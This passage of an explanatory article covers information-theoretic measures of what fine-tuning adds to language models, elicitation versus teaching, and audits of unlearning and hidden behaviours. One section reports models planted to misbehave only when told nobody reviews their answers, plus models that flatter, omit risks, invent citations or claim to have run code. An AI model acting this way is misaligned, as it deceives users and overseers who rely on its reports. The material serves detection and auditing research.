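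Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, at 2 bits per answer. After training on 200 questions, both need 0.5 bits per new answer, which means they give the correct option a probability of about 71%. One had the skill all along and improves fully after the first example. The other improves only after 100 examples, and for simplicity we assume it does so all at once.

| | Skill already present | Skill learned from the data |
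|---|---|---|
| Cost before improvement | 1 × 2 = 2 bits | 100 × 2 = 200 bits |
| Cost after improvement | 199 × 0.5 = 99.5 bits | 100 × 0.5 = 50 bits |
| Total message | 101.5 bits | 250 bits |
| Cost of 200 answers under the final model | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| EDL | 1.5 bits | 150 bits |

The two models have the same scores before and after training and differ only in the path between those scores. An older measure, surplus description length, compares the message with the best possible model, which is usually unknown. EDL uses the model that training produced, so researchers can calculate it from an ordinary training log and a test set.

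### Random labels, settled rules and answer formats

If the labels are random, EDL is zero on average for a well-calibrated model. Each label takes 2 bits to encode on a four-option question, and new labels still take 2 bits after training, because memorizing one random answer doesn't help predict another. Researchers can therefore check their measurement on shuffled labels, where a clearly positive EDL would mean that something was wrong with it. Training that makes the model worse on new questions can push EDL below zero.

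If a model has never learned a set of independent facts, fine-tuning on them is like fine-tuning on random labels, and the EDL stays near zero however many facts the model memorizes. The EDL can also be as low as 1.5 bits if the model had already learned the facts before fine-tuning. A low EDL is therefore evidence of hidden knowledge only if performance on the test questions has improved.

EDL is also the wrong number for the counting argument. A model can memorize 1,000 random four-option answers (2,000 bits) with an EDL of zero. If someone then tested it on the same questions, it would seem to have produced 2,000 bits that fine-tuning did not supply. The safe figure is the length of the whole message, because Bob could rebuild the model from that message. But even the whole message leaves out the questions, which Bob already has, so a question that states a removed fact can teach the model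 that fact without adding to the message's length.

One label can make a large difference when the model already contains most of the required information. Suppose the weights hold all 1,000 valve settings but don't specify whether to report them as they are or reversed. A single label supplies that missing bit, and the model then gets all 1,000 right.

Donoway and colleagues describe the general case as a learner choosing among m possible rules, where one example eliminates all but one rule. They write that a yes-or-no label can then have log₂ m bits of mutual information with the rule. That can't be right for more than two rules, because mutual information never exceeds the entropy of the label, which is at most 1 bit here. If only one of 1,024 rules predicts "yes", a "yes" identifies the rule and supplies 10 bits, but it occurs only once in 1,024 times, so the average label supplies about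 0.01 bits. The main point still holds, because one bit that selects the right rule can improve the answers to any number of questions.

The answer format can distort the measurement. A model that can already answer a question, but has never done so in the form "The answer is X", at first gives the extra words low probability. This raises its EDL even though it is learning nothing about the subject. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself or teaching the format beforehand.

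The result also depends on what the test covers. If valve questions make up 1% of the test, an improvement of 1 bit on each lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits. An evaluator who wants to detect a rare danger needs a test devoted to it.

EDL also depends on the training algorithm. If a lower learning rate made the first model in the example need 50 labels to improve instead of one, its EDL would be 75 bits instead of 1.5, even with the same starting weights. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence desirable, because some algorithms extract information more efficiently than others. Comparing two models under one algorithm is reasonable, but the result still depends on that algorithm as well as the weights.

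### Eliciting a skill and teaching one

Elicitation means bringing out an ability that a model already has. An earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2025), measured how few parameters must be trained to do this. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands. The relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered fit an S-shaped logistic curve across tasks, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

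At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, which is very little for a broad skill, while 10,000 hold up to 160,000 bits, enough to store the answers to 80,000 four-option questions. The results from fine-tuning the fewest parameters are therefore much stronger evidence that the original weights supplied the ability.

*Bits That Count* (2026), a companion to the paper that defines EDL, compares elicitation with teaching on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of what the model could do. Donoway and colleagues report that the experiments covered Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a one-billion-weight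 model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

As the dataset grew, EDL per example fell from the start in elicitation, because each new example added less than the one before, but rose at first in teaching. A simple model explains the rise by assuming that a skill has many parts, so early examples cover too few of them to help much on new questions. With 100 equally common parts, EDL per example peaks at about 179 examples and then falls. A researcher whose smallest dataset had 500 examples would see only the fall and could mistake teaching for elicitation.

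The most relevant experiment varied what a model knew before fine-tuning. Once the model had been taught multiplication in one notation, fine-tuning it on a later multiplication task elicited what it already knew instead of teaching it the skill, and the information required fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This shows that prior knowledge causes the difference, which a comparison of easy and hard tasks could not show. Knowledge suppressed by unlearning might not be as easy to detect.

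Donoway and colleagues also report how much information a small set of trainable parameters could absorb before training only those parameters did clearly worse than full fine-tuning. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit per parameter for teaching. They have no theory that predicts these values, so using them as a threshold for judging unlearned models would be premature.

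### Fine-tuning a small share of the parameters

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) turned a related idea into an audit. They fine-tuned a random subset of a model's parameters, usually for 100 steps, on blatant examples of a behavior. Another language model then scored how strongly the behavior appeared in answers to new prompts. They repeated the test on control models that lacked the behavior, or on control behaviors that the model was not known to have.

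In one set of experiments, Kane and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack couldn't distinguish these models from well-behaved controls. When the researchers fine-tuned 5% of the parameters, every misbehaving model showed its hidden behavior more strongly than its control did.

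| Model and hidden behavior | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five Qwen3-8B models, each with one behavior, such as flattery or omitting risks | Matched models without it | Clearest difference at 3–10% of parameters for most behaviors, 10–50% for laziness |
| Seven Qwen3-14B models from AuditBench, a set of models with planted behaviors | Ordinary Qwen3-14B | Clearest difference at 10–20% |
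| Gemma 3 27B, expressions of distress | Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B | Difference at 15–25% |
| Gemma 3 27B, expressions of distress | Answering in Greek, or constantly mentioning birds | 5% was enough for distress, while the others needed at least 25% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, claiming to have run code | Angry outbursts, or recommending hard drugs | At 5%, a score of 0.64 against 0.00 for both others |

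The 0.64 means that training 5% of the parameters produced the behavior 64% as strongly as training all of them. Nobody had planted this behavior in Qwen, and an earlier large prompt search had found it but neither of the two control behaviors. The AuditBench test is encouraging for a different reason, which is that the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviors. For example, the training examples for a model that invented citations added a false author to a real paper.

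This audit compares how easily models learn rather than strictly counting bits. The smallest standard LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama has about 3 million parameters, and 5% of those can hold 2.4 million bits, far more than a bad habit requires, so the evidence comes entirely from the controls. The useful share of parameters varied. With too few, the models learned nothing, and with too many, every model learned the behavior. An auditor should therefore test several shares and decide in advance how to interpret the results.

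Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behavior. They chose the seven AuditBench models partly because the models' behaviors were clear, so the method's success on all seven is not an estimate of its detection rate. When they compared the five Qwen3-8B models with one another instead of with controls, the method identified the hidden behavior in four.

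They also tested tendencies rather than removed knowledge. Any capable model can write an angry reply, but it can't state a random valve setting it never learned. For unlearning, the natural control would be a reference model.

### Why needing many bits doesn't prove absence

If a small update restores a large body of independent knowledge, the original weights must have held most of it. A smaller update may exist even if every one tried so far is large, because each successful attack only puts an upper limit on the information needed. A better algorithm or a better-chosen example can lower that limit.

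Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, give an example of how much the training algorithm matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by changing only a few numbers that adjust the existing weights along fixed directions. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and is rewarded for correct answers.

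| Numbers trained | Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 83% | 91% |
| 120 | 84% | 95% |

Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning, so an evaluator who tried only supervised fine-tuning would have greatly overestimated the information required. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that a model imitating solutions must also store their irrelevant details, such as wording, while a reward indicates what matters. Relearning attacks on unlearned models usually imitate example text, so estimates based on them may also be too high.

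Some of the improvement on GSM8K may come from learning the answer format. In another set of the paper's results, the model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, and training 13 numbers raised that only to 91.8%. The effect was larger on harder problems, such as the AMC23 competition problems, where accuracy rose from 30.0% to 54.5%. Across six tests, training the 13 numbers achieved about two-thirds of the average gain from training all 7.6 billion weights.

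The bound also depends on what is counted. The reinforcement learning run on GSM8K used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes, for a total of 90,000 rewards. If each reward indicates only whether an answer was right or wrong, the training signal could carry up to 90,000 bits, but the update can hold only 208 bits. Both figures are valid upper limits on what training added, and the smaller one is more informative.

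*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the quantity that all these methods approximate. The complexity of a task at a given score is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. A program that can use a model's weights may be much shorter, and the difference in length is the information the model holds about the task. The program can contain training examples, new weights or a prompt, so the definition covers every kind of attack.

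No general procedure can find the shortest program, so the experiments also give only upper limits on program length. They covered models with 3 to 32 billion weights on mathematics, translation and instruction following. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. Before post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, reaching the best scores typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude. It may have taught the models something new, but strong performance was already possible after pretraining, although it required enormous programs.

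Proving that a model holds a skill this way also requires a lower bound on the length of any program that performs the skill without the model. Fano's inequality gives such a bound for 1,000 random answers, but for most skills nobody knows how to prove one. Comparing an unlearned model with a reference model doesn't avoid the problem, because both figures would be upper bounds.

A high count can be misleading, as it is for the version of the multiplier network with a separate multiplier for each bit. Restoring all 1,000 bits by fine-tuning changes 1,000 weights, an update of up to 16,000 bits, which is more than enough to have supplied the answers. But someone who knows how the network is built can restore the same bits with a 50-character command that sets every multiplier to 1. That command is 400 bits long, so at least 600 of the 1,000 bits must have been in the weights.
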